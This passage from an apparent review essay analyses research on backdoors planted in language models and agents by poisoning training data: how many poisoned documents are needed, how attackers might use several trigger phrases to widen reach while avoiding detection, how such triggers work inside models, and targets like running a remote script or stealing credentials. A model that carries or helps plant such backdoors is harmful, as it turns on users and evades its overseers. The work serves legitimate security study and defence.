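| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Someone who sends one request containing the path therefore faces a risk of about one in two. Hu and colleagues defend the higher count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for an attack that takes over a machine. But the figure can't be compared directly with the attack success rates in earlier sections, because those are closer to the single-answer column.

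Repeating a prompt that has failed also does not help the attacker much. Only 10.5% of prompts with the rare string produced the command at least once in 32 answers, compared with the roughly 44% expected if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per answer. The backdoor evidently works fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the others.

The two tests in the table used different requests as well as different triggers, so they don't show whether everyday triggers work better than rare ones. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or servers, and the example Hu and colleagues print mentions a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is close to a normal response to such a request. For the rare string, they used unrelated shell tasks and removed any that involved downloading or installing, so the agent had to depart much further from what the user had asked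 for.

In the controls, unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did on ordinary shell tasks. But Hu and colleagues report no test of poisoned models on the same setup requests with a different path. Some of the 92.7% could therefore come from the type of request rather than the word "anthropic", and the false activation rate on setup requests is unknown.

### Whether the two studies conflict

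The two studies measured different things, although their headline claims sound opposed. Souly and colleagues report that a fixed number of poisoned documents works at any model size, while Hu and colleagues report that success rises with size. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training data grew, which separates the effect of the number from the effect of the share. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, every model trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the number and the share were both constant and only model size changed. They also measured success after three stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during and straight after pretraining.

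The figure of 250 does not carry over. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, and none of the finished agents produced the command. For their main runs, they report 50,000 documents at a rate of 0.01%, which implies about 500,000 at 0.1%.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the documents. The agent study's averaged about 200 tokens, by the same arithmetic, and those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. The smallest number of poisoned documents that had any effect on a 4B agent was 2,500, which is about as much text as the 250 longer ones. With the rare string, that agent produced the command in at least one of 32 answers for only 1.4% of prompts, whereas the 250 longer documents were enough to produce gibberish reliably.

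Hu and colleagues also made three runs that come closer to testing a fixed number of poisoned documents. Each used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens of training data for the small, medium and large models. The success rates over 32 answers were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so they neither stayed constant nor rose with model size. The attack on the medium model succeeded more often than it had with ten times as many poisoned documents and more clean data, when the average was 4.0%. With one run per setting, chance could explain much of this, so it remains open whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor.

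The effect of model size is also less settled than the averages suggest. With the file path, the three runs of the smallest model ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%, and those of the medium model from 24.4% to 83.5%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency for a poison without a trigger. They biased models towards one company over a competitor and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models may retain a rare conditional rule better than a general preference, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

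Evidence from fine-tuning agents also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to add a credential-stealing tool call to its normal work when the system date reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. The backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, and it formed in most cases only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make a chat model answer in German. The models and training methods also differ, but a likely reason is that a chat model can already write German, while the agent has to learn the specific string for the extra tool call.

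When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors had a false activation rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the poisoned examples determine whether the model learns the behaviour, and the clean ones keep it tied to the trigger.

### Getting the documents into the data

The count of poisoned documents leaves out the work of placing them. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

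0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, and nearly 400 million to match Hu and colleagues' 500,000. An attack that looks easy for gibberish is therefore much harder for a malicious command, at least by this route.

Even the lower figure is probably optimistic for the attacker. Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into saved copies of pages and counted every page with comments as one where an attacker could post. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain a small fraction of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting web text with a model, as some developers now do, removes gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of false claims survive.

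Anthropic argues that access to the training data is a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page would enter the data could make that page longer.

### Two kinds of attacker

Whether an attacker should add a second phrase depends on who will produce the trigger. An attacker who types it, or plants it on a page that a model will read, decides when it appears, so one phrase is enough. A second would not let the attacker activate the backdoor on any more inputs, though it could serve as a spare if somebody discovered the first.

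An attacker who waits for other people to write the phrase has no such control. The backdoor can only activate on inputs that happen to contain a trigger phrase, and the share of such inputs is the attack's reach. Suppose that phrase i appears in an input with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that an input contains none of the phrases is the product of the (1 − pᵢ), so the reach is

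R = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If the attack success rate is s for every phrase, the backdoor activates on a share s · R of all inputs.

In an example with invented numbers, each trigger phrase appears independently in 2% of inputs. The reach of ten phrases, the share of inputs containing at least one of them, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. At an attack success rate of 90%, the backdoor activates on about 16.5% of inputs. If each phrase needs 250 poisoned documents, and learning one doesn't reduce the number needed for the next, ten phrases need 2,500 documents. The table extends the example.

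| Phrase count | Reach | Inputs that activate the backdoor | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 250 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 1,250 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.5% | 2,500 |
| 35 | 50.7% | 45.6% | 8,750 |
| 114 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 28,500 |

At first, reach grows almost in proportion to the number of phrases, because few inputs contain two of them. Later phrases increasingly appear in inputs that another phrase already covers. Raising coverage from 50% to 90% takes more than twice as many phrases as raising it from zero to 50%. The last column depends on the assumption that the model learns each phrase separately, and the next section covers measurements of whether it does.

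Treating the phrases as independent is also an assumption, and it usually overstates the attacker's reach. Ten phrases at 2% each would reach 20% if they never appeared together, which is only slightly more than if they were independent, but they would reach only 2%, the same as one phrase, if they always appeared together. Ten names from the same film would be a poor choice, since a review that mentions one is likely to mention others.

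Reach per input isn't always what matters. An attacker who wants to skew a company's sentiment statistics needs the backdoor to activate on many inputs, but one who wants to steal a user's credentials needs it to activate once. With one phrase at 2% and a success rate of 90%, a user who sends q independent requests sets off the backdoor at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.9)^q

which is about 60% for 50 requests. Waiting for more requests can thus replace adding more phrases. Real requests from one person are not independent, and somebody who never writes about a subject won't write the phrase however long the attacker waits. More phrases would help to reach such people.

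A single phrase can also have a very high reach if the attacker targets a narrow set of inputs. The word "anthropic" in a file path is rare across all users but could appear in a large share of requests at one company. Different paths containing the word count as one phrase because the shared word is what matters. Hu and colleagues tested 982 paths that were absent from the poisoned documents, and after the first stage of clean training the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on these paths, compared with 92.2% on paths it had seen. The date trigger described earlier can have a reach of 100% once the year changes.

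### Common phrases

An attacker who waits for other people to type the phrase benefits from a common one, because reach rises with each pᵢ. If the attacker types it themselves, a rare phrase is safer, since each time it appears in someone else's input it could expose the backdoor. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the backdoor succeeds 90% of the time. A phrase found in 2% of requests would activate it 18,000 times a day, and somebody would probably notice, whereas one found in one request in a hundred million would activate it by accident about once every 111 days.

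An attacker who waits for ordinary inputs to trigger the backdoor can't avoid this exposure, because the same activations that carry out the attack might reveal it. In the illustration with ten phrases, an owner who tested the model on 1,000 typical inputs would get the target output from about 165 of them. The attack could stay hidden only if that output looked plausible, as a favourable review might, or if the owner's test inputs differed from those the attacker cared about.

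As the toy classifier suggested, common phrases are also likely to cost more to teach. The results of Souly and colleagues are for nonsense strings and invented Latin words, which clean text hardly ever contains. Suppose instead that a phrase appears in m poisoned documents and in c clean ones, and that the model has no other way to tell them apart. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best it can do is match the frequencies it has seen, so it gives the target output with probability

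m / (m + c)

For a nonsense string, the number of clean occurrences, c, is zero, so the probability is 1 regardless of the size of the training data. A phrase that appears in one of every 100,000 documents has 1,000 clean occurrences in training data of 100 million documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the probability is then 20%, and raising it to 90% takes 9,000. Doubling the training data doubles the number of poisoned documents needed. The probability depends on the share of poisoned documents among those that contain the phrase, rather than their share of all the training data.

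This calculation is simplified, since a real model can also pick up on other features of the poisoned documents. But it suggests that 250 documents per phrase is far too few if the phrases in the table are as common in the pretraining data as in users' inputs. A phrase that appears in 2% of 100 million documents would appear in two million clean ones, compared with 250 poisoned ones. An attacker who waits would do better to poison fine-tuning data, where even a familiar name may appear only a few times, or to use a phrase like the file path, which is probably rare on the public web but common on the machines the attacker wants to reach.

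## What changes as phrases are added

Multiplying the effort needed for one phrase by the number of phrases assumes that a model learns each phrase separately, so that an extra phrase takes as much effort as the first and doesn't weaken it. Two studies from 2025 tested parts of this assumption and seem to disagree. In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that a model partly forgets its old phrases when it learns new ones. Sivapiromrat and colleagues (2025) found that three phrases work as well together as each does alone.

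### Adding phrases one after another

Yan and colleagues studied how a backdoor can reach more users. Americans write "truck" where the British write "lorry", so a backdoor triggered by only one of these words misses many users. An attacker can train a backdoored model further on poisoned examples with the second word, then do the same for a third. The researchers measured how well this works for existing attacks, which they used as baselines for their own.

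The simplest attack was BadNets, which inserts a trigger word and changes the label. It was tested on BLOOM-7B, an open multilingual model, using SST-2, a dataset of texts with positive or negative sentiment. The first word took 4,102 seconds of training, the second 428 and the third 474. The first took longer mostly because the model also trained on clean examples of the ordinary task, which it did not have to learn again. Each new word reached an attack success rate of 100%. Accuracy on clean text fell from 92.5% with one word to 90.0% with three, but on three other models it fell by at most 1.5 points.

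The older words lost more of their effect. On LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, their success rates fell by roughly 10% to 40%, and the loss grew as more words were added. Yan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the model needs a lot of training to react reliably to a new word, and that training can overwrite what it learnt before.

Forgetting reduces the reach gained by adding phrases. In the earlier example of ten phrases at 2% each, the backdoor activated on about 16.5% of inputs. If the newest phrase still succeeds 90% of the time but the other nine have dropped to 60%, the backdoor activates on about 12%.

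### The cost of ten words

In a longer experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten common English words to LLaMA3-8B as triggers, one after another. They chose words that different groups, such as office workers, programmers and users of internet slang, might favour. The target output was a sentence telling the user to click on a malicious link, and 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The table shows the results for a baseline modelled on the Sleeper Agents work of Hubinger and colleagues.

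| Word added | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Training time (s) | Running total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lorry | 91% | 81% | 4,754 | 4,754 |
| truck | 99% | 86% | 152 | 4,906 |
| compliance | 98% | 60% | 149 | 5,055 |
| honestly | 99% | 67% | 148 | 5,203 |
| report | 99% | 25% | 151 | 5,354 |
| secret | 97% | 25% | 152 | 5,506 |
| btw | 92% | 18% | 148 | 5,654 |
| balance | 100% | 53% | 151 | 5,805 |
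| debug | 100% | 52% | 149 | 5,954 |
| dataset | 99% | 56% | 152 | 6,106 |

Each extra word took about 150 seconds, so the time for K words is close to

T(K) = 4,754 + 150 · (K − 1)

The time required grows linearly but slowly with the number of words. Ten words took 28% longer than one, and at this rate the attacker could add about 32 words before the time doubled.

The total time does not account for forgetting. Each success rate is for a word the model had just learnt, so the table does not show how well "lorry" still worked after the model had learnt "dataset". An attacker could try to prevent forgetting by repeating the old words' examples in every round. If training time is proportional to the number of poisoned examples, the second round would then take 300 seconds, the third 450, and so on. Ten words would take about 12,850 seconds, and the total would grow roughly with the square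 of the number of phrases.

The false activation rates are a bigger problem for the attacker than the training time. They measure how often the model gave the target output without the trigger, and at worst it recommended the malicious link in answer to most ordinary requests. High false activation rates also make the success rates less impressive. The model gave the target output on 91% of prompts with "lorry" and 81% of prompts without it, a difference of only 10 points, compared with 74 points for "btw".

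Yan and colleagues argue that the model mistakes clean inputs for triggered ones because several triggers overlap in meaning. Their figures give this little support, since the false activation rate did not rise consistently as phrases were added. It was 81% with a single word, fell to 18% by the seventh, and then rose above 50% again.

They also suggest that common words inevitably risk false positives. But when they tested the composite attack of Huang and colleagues on the same ten words, its false activation rate was 16% for the first word and at most 2% for the rest. That attack needs a second part of the trigger in the system prompt, and it trains the model on many examples that pair an incomplete trigger with a normal answer. The high rates in the table may therefore come more from a lack of such examples than from the words. The extra examples take time to train on. The composite attack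 took about 444 seconds for each word after the first, and 9,014 seconds in total for all ten.

### Tying many words to one vector

Yan and colleagues propose an attack that does not require retraining the model for each word. The attacker first learns a vector that steers the model towards the target output when it appears among a prompt's embeddings, and trains the model to react to it. The vector does not have to match any real word. The attacker then shifts an ordinary word's embedding towards this vector until the model reacts to the word in the same way. Adding a second word requires only a small shift to that word's embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

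Each extra trigger word took about half a second to add. The earlier words kept working because adding a word changes only that word's embedding. The words could also come from different languages. In a test with English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the attack success rate averaged 99.25% across two models.

Yan and colleagues describe their attack as thousands of times faster than traditional methods, which is true only of the time per extra word in some of their comparisons. The first word still takes as long as before. All ten words took about 4,800 seconds, about 22 minutes less than the 6,106 seconds for the baseline in the table. For someone who can already train a model with eight billion parameters, avoiding forgetting probably matters more than the time saved.

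The attack also requires full control of the model. Yan and colleagues assume a malicious provider who controls all the training data and the whole training process, then offers the finished model for download or as a service. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data can't set a word's embedding directly.

More trigger words also weakened one defence. TextGuard splits a text into groups of words, classifies each group separately and takes a majority vote, so that the groups without a trigger can outvote the one that has it. It lowered the attack success rate to 62% for a backdoor with one trigger word but left it at 100% for a backdoor with three. Yan and colleagues explain that more of the groups contained a trigger word, which implies that each test text contained several trigger words. An attacker who waits for other people to write any one of the phrases would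 not gain much from this effect.

### Training the phrases together

Sivapiromrat and colleagues put all their phrases into the training data from the start. In their scenario, the attacker contributes examples to a developer's instruction-tuning data but has no access to the model. The data covered ten tasks with about 500 examples each, so 150 poisoned examples per phrase made up about 3% of the data for one phrase and 9% for three. They trained some models on a single phrase and others on all three, then compared the attack success rates. As a baseline, they also tested "Tom Jerry", which did not appear in the poisoned examples.

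| Model and training | James Bond | Martin King | Paris France | Tom Jerry (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, one phrase | 89.45% | 90.11% | 91.67% | 19.87% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, all three | 88.21% | 90.23% | 91.47% | 20.98% |
| Gemma 2-2B, one phrase | 98.55% | 95.88% | 94.44% | 20.11% |
| Gemma 2-2B, all three | 98.82% | 96.54% | 94.92% | 21.73% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, one phrase | 89.05% | 90.88% | 91.18% | 18.76% |
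| Qwen 2.5-3B, all three | 89.12% | 92.33% | 90.72% | 18.37% |

Training the phrases together never changed a success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Six of the nine rates rose and three fell, as one would expect from noise. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report two success rates for a Llama model trained with only the phrase "James Bond", 89.45% in this experiment and 86.76% in another. That 2.69-point gap is larger than any change from training the phrases together.

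The floor hardly moved either, so the extra phrases did not make the models noticeably more likely to misclassify text in general.

### Why only one study found forgetting

The order of training can explain the difference. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on the poisoned examples for two phrases, and g₁ and g₂ the gradients of those losses. Suppose that the model has learnt the first phrase and now trains only on the second. One step with learning rate η changes the first phrase's loss by about

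ΔL₁ ≈ −η g₁ · g₂

The loss rises if the two gradients conflict, just as it did when a victim fine-tuned the poisoned models of Kurita and colleagues.

If the model trains on both phrases at once, each step follows the sum of the two gradients, and the change is about

ΔL₁ ≈ −η (‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂)

The additional term, the squared length of g₁, always pushes L₁ down. It is close to zero while the model responds well to the first phrase, but it grows when other updates weaken that response, so joint training can repair the damage as it occurs. Training on one phrase after another lacks this term, so the damage builds up. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that old words lost more of their effect as more new ones followed.

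Yan and colleagues also used larger models and trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained all the weights of smaller models. Neither study varied only the order, so sequential training is likely but not proven to be the cause of forgetting.

The intensity of the later training probably matters as well. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a BadNets backdoor on additional samples. Its attack success rate was 88% after 1,000 samples and 64% after 3,000, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 17% over the same range. Training that harms the ordinary task this much is likely to damage a backdoor too.

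*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes a milder case, in which models with eight backdoors trained for another 20 steps on ordinary web text, about 20,000 sequences in all. The backdoors worked as well afterwards as before.

When an attacker poisons a single dataset, the model usually learns all the phrases together because developers shuffle their data. Forgetting earlier phrases is more of a concern when the attacker keeps adding phrases to a finished model, or when the poison reaches the developer in successive updates.

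In Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiments and Yan and colleagues' baselines, the total amount of poison grew with the number of phrases. The results on coexistence therefore show that phrases need not interfere with one another when each has its own examples, but not that phrases can be added without adding poison.

### Phrases that resemble one another

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tested whether one phrase can make another more effective. They kept "James Bond" and added two phrases made from words with nearby embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". For one model they chose the phrases from the ten nearest candidates, for another from those ranked 11 to 50, and for a third from those ranked 51 to 100. They then inserted a whole phrase, one of its words, or the phrase with other tokens in the middle. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3.2-3B.

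| Phrases in training | Whole phrase | "James" | "Bond" | Split by 1 token | Split by 2 tokens | Split by 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" only | 86.76% | 42.73% | 40.76% | 74.28% | 50.00% | 43.72% |
| With nearest phrases | 88.16% | 70.90% | 51.81% | 89.09% | 89.78% | 86.43% |
| With ranks 11–50 | 88.47% | 52.12% | 46.43% | 82.16% | 75.16% | 65.32% |
| With ranks 51–100 | 88.21% | 43.00% | 44.81% | 70.34% | 51.12% | 45.73% |

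Adding similar phrases to the training data hardly changed the success rate for the complete phrase, but incomplete or split versions triggered the backdoor much more often. "James" alone worked 70.90% of the time, up from 42.73%. Splitting the phrase with 20 tokens left its success rate almost unchanged, whereas in the model trained on a single phrase, the split phrase worked no better than "James" alone. The Qwen and Gemma models showed the same pattern.

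The gain came from the similarity of the added phrases, not from the extra poison. All three models with additional phrases had the same number of phrases, but the one with the most distant phrases did hardly better than the model with only "James Bond".

A small change to the toy classifier shows why similarity helps. Instead of giving each phrase its own number, let the classifier compare the phrase's embedding, e, with a learnt vector, v, so that the phrase adds v · e to the score. A poisoned example with phrase i moves v by a small amount, a, in the direction eᵢ. This raises the score of another phrase, j, by a · (eᵢ · eⱼ). If every embedding has length one, eᵢ · eⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two phrases, c, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose there are K phrases with m poisoned examples each, and every pair has similarity c. Each phrase's score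 then grows as if the phrase had

m · (1 + (K − 1) · c)

examples of its own. For three phrases with 150 examples each, that is 150 if they are unrelated and 300 if their similarity is 0.5. The formula treats every update as equally large, although updates shrink as the model learns, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues interpret the results for split phrases as a long-range dependency, meaning that the model still connects the two words across many tokens. A simpler explanation accounts for most of the effect. In the model with the nearest phrases, each word had become a fairly strong trigger by itself. "James" left about 29% of texts with their correct label, and "Bond" left about 48%. With a floor of 20%, only 80% of texts had a correct label to lose. If the two words acted independently on those texts, together they would leave

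0.80 × (0.291 / 0.80) × (0.482 / 0.80) ≈ 0.175

correct, for a success rate of about 82.5%. The measured rate was 86.43%. The tokens in the middle may have added something as well, since some were first names like "Henry" and this model had learnt to react to "Jim" and "John".

A looser trigger helps an attacker who waits for other people to write the phrase, but it is also a risk. "James" appears in far more texts than "James Bond", so the backdoor activates on more inputs, including many that the attacker did not intend. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report no baseline activation rate for the models with similar phrases, so it is unclear how often an unrelated name would activate them.

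*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar effect in a defence where the defender plants harmless triggers to teach the model to ignore such patterns and follow the instruction. Using more than two triggers generally helped, but with six the model became more sensitive to anything that looked like a trigger, including the attacker's.

### Beyond three phrases

Three phrases, or even ten words, are still a small number. The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* were trained on all eight of their phrases together. Poisoned sequences for each phrase made up 1% of every batch of 1,024 sequences over 50 steps, or about 500 sequences per phrase and 4,100 in total. The models usually learnt all eight backdoors, and the paper excludes cases where a model failed to learn one.

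The eight backdoors could affect one another even though their trigger phrases used unrelated words. When Llama-3.1-8B learnt to ignore the phrase for German output, the phrase for French output also stopped working. The same happened to the French phrase when the model learnt to ignore the phrases that controlled upper and lower case. But learning to ignore a phrase that produced one fixed sentence left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Phrases can therefore interact through their target outputs as well as their wording.

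Research on model ownership has added far more phrases to a single model. An owner can train a model to give a particular response to a secret prompt, called a key, and later use the key to check whether someone else's service runs a copy. This works like a fixed-phrase backdoor but serves the owner's interests. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 key-response pairs to Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. Each key was 16 tokens long and had its own one-token response.

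The choice of responses, rather than the number of keys, limited how many pairs could be added. When ordinary English keys had random tokens as responses, the model's general performance dropped significantly beyond 256 pairs. Nasery and colleagues avoided this by choosing responses that were already plausible but not likely outputs of the original model, which require a smaller change to it. This may also explain why Hu and colleagues found it easier to plant a command in their agents when it was close to the user's request than when it was unrelated.

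Each key-response pair became more fragile as more were added. After ordinary instruction tuning, the model still gave the right response to 77% of keys when there were 1,024 of them and to a little over 60% when there were 8,192. Nasery and colleagues found that the average probability of the right response fell as they added pairs, so more of the pairs were close to being forgotten from the start. The larger set still had more surviving keys in total, with more than 4,900 compared with about 790.

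These figures indicate capacity but don't predict how a multi-phrase backdoor would behave. The owner controls the training and can take steps to keep the model close to the original. Each key also has its own response, so each output usually has only one phrase. An attacker's phrases all share one target output, which the model has to learn only once, but sharing it may also make the model more likely to react to the wrong phrases.

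### Many phrases on a fixed budget

In all the experiments so far, a new phrase brought new poisoned examples with it. An attacker who can place only a limited number of examples has to divide them among the phrases. If M is the total and each of K phrases gets M/K, the formula for similar phrases becomes

M · c + (M / K) · (1 − c)

The first term doesn't depend on the number of phrases, so related phrases always share a fraction c of the whole budget, while unrelated phrases, with c = 0, get only M/K each. The table shows the equivalent number of examples per phrase for a budget of 2,500.

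| Phrase count | Unrelated (c = 0) | Slightly similar (c = 0.1) | Similar (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 250 | 475 | 1,375 |
| 25 | 100 | 340 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 25 | 273 | 1,263 |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor and 100 were not. If the same threshold applied to every phrase here, ten unrelated phrases would all work and twenty-five would all fail, so the attack would collapse rather than weaken gradually. In the toy model, even slight similarity between the phrases would prevent this collapse, although a real model may not share what it learns across phrases so evenly.

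Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *GREAT*. They poisoned preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers use these judgements to train chatbots. The triggers were angry sentences, and the target output was a harmful answer to a violent request. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and used either one randomly chosen sentence or 100 of them. With 100, each sentence appeared only about four times. They measured success with the sentences from training and with angry sentences the model had not seen.

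| Model | Trained, 1 sentence | Trained, 100 sentences | Unseen, 1 sentence | Unseen, 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 38.4% | 35.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 70.0% | 60.5% | 44.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.0% | 59.8% | 43.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% | 63.7% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 66.6% | 49.1% | 62.4% |

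Each sentence had about a hundredth as many examples as before, yet success with trained sentences fell by only 0.7 to 9.5 points. Dutta and colleagues used 200 prompts for each test, so a drop of a few points on one model could be chance, but success fell on all six. Success with unseen sentences rose by 10 to 17 points.

The baseline for these rates is high. Dutta and colleagues also trained models whose only trigger was the word "SUDO", which has nothing to do with anger. Those models still gave harmful answers to between 20% and 49% of violent requests that included an angry sentence they hadn't seen in training. Models trained on a single angry sentence did so for 24% to 50%, which is hardly higher. Training on one angry sentence therefore taught the models little beyond that sentence. Training on a hundred taught them something about angry language in general, so the backdoor was no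 longer tied to fixed phrases.

With a budget of 10%, Dutta and colleagues compared using one trigger sentence with using 2,000. Using 2,000 raised success with trained sentences by 1.5 to 6.5 points on five models and lowered it by 4.2 on the sixth. A likely reason for the gains is that repeating one sentence changes little once the model has learnt it, whereas examples with new sentences can still teach it something.

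When Dutta and colleagues varied the number of sentences on Llama-3.2-1B, now choosing representative ones, success with unseen sentences peaked at 100 sentences for the 1% budget and 2,000 for the 10% budget, then declined. They attribute the decline to each sentence appearing too rarely for the model to link it to the target output. The toy formula doesn't predict this decline, so a real model seems to need some repetition of the same wording even when the phrases are related.

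All of these sentences express anger, so they correspond to the columns for similar phrases. None of these experiments divides a fixed budget of poisoned examples among unrelated phrases, such as the names of a film character, a city and a software product. An attacker who wants to trigger the backdoor on more inputs may well prefer such phrases, because they seldom appear together. But they have little in common, so each would probably need enough poisoned examples for the model to learn it separately.

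## What the phrase does inside the model

A model could store a backdoor in two ways. It could work like a lookup table, with an entry that links the phrase directly to an output and has no other use. Or the phrase could trigger an ability the model already has, such as writing French or answering a request it would normally refuse. A second phrase would take as much training as the first if each needs its own lookup entry. If both trigger the same ability, the model would only need to learn to recognise the second phrase.

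The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, the family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put two trigger phrases into the pretraining data. The three-word Latin phrase mentioned earlier switches English text to French, and the second switches it to German.

### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter. They copy hidden states or component outputs from one run into another, using three runs in total. In the clean run, the model reads an English passage followed by the real phrase, and the researchers save every component's output. In the corrupt run, other text replaces the phrase, so the model continues in English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run but replaces one component's output with the one saved from the clean run. If this makes the model more likely to continue in French,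 that component carries information about the phrase.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, measures this lean with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The share of the effect that a component restores is

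Recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

In their runs, the median logit difference was about 5.5 with the phrase and −0.9 in the corrupt run. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 2.3 would recover 50% of the gap. Researchers can also do the reverse and copy a corrupt state into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the clean state it replaces.

The result depends on what replaces the phrase. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used ten fake Latin phrases for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one, which separates the effect of the phrase from that of Latin in general. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise, but in six of ten test cases this made the model write garbage, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, so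 they repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the phrase.

### Recognising the phrase

In the 8B model, attention has to combine information from the nine tokens of the French phrase. Each attention layer contains several heads, which do this in parallel. Each position can only receive information from itself and earlier positions, so the last token of the phrase is the first position where information about all nine can be combined.

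Lasnier and colleagues found that this information collects at the last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8B model's layers, for both languages. In the 24B model it took four to seven layers, so the deeper network needed little extra depth for this step. In the 1B model, the signal for the German phrase instead formed first at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

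Kulumba and colleagues place this step slightly later in the 8B model, in layers 3 to 7 of 32. They found no dominant head there. The strongest head contributed about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together 20% to 25%. The exact timing is uncertain, because restoring the last token's state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the phrase, but 47% when ordinary words replaced it. The 47% figure fits better with the earlier estimate.

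The model does not match the phrase as an exact string. The phrase succeeded 98.9% of the time in its normal word order, between 96.2% and 96.6% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% when completely reversed. But when Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model leaned towards French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% when the phrase was intact.

They propose that some heads assemble each word from its tokens and the model then adds up the results. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why word order matters so little, though not why the reversal does worse. They suggest that the reversal moves words out of the positions that later heads learned to read them from. A sum could also explain why parts of a phrase often work alone, as Sivapiromrat and colleagues found, since some of the contributions may be enough. The tests of word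 order don't show whether two of the three Latin words would be enough.

Two other papers also find that triggers affect attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that heads in backdoored models, especially the top 1%, attend more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, while clean models show no such difference. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce very consistent attention patterns in certain heads across several models. These findings are compatible with the many small contributions in Gaperon, because a head can attend strongly to a token and still contribute little to the output.

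### Position and fragments

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested how exact a trigger has to be when the target output is an answer to a harmful request. They planted backdoors in two chat models and inserted each trigger phrase at the start, middle or end of 50 requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model and trigger phrase | Start | Middle | End |
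|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B, "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that position has minimal effect fits the date phrase on Llama but not "Discussing OpenAI", which on both models worked less than half as often at the end of a request as elsewhere. With 50 requests per test, chance could explain a gap of ten points but is unlikely to explain one of 48.

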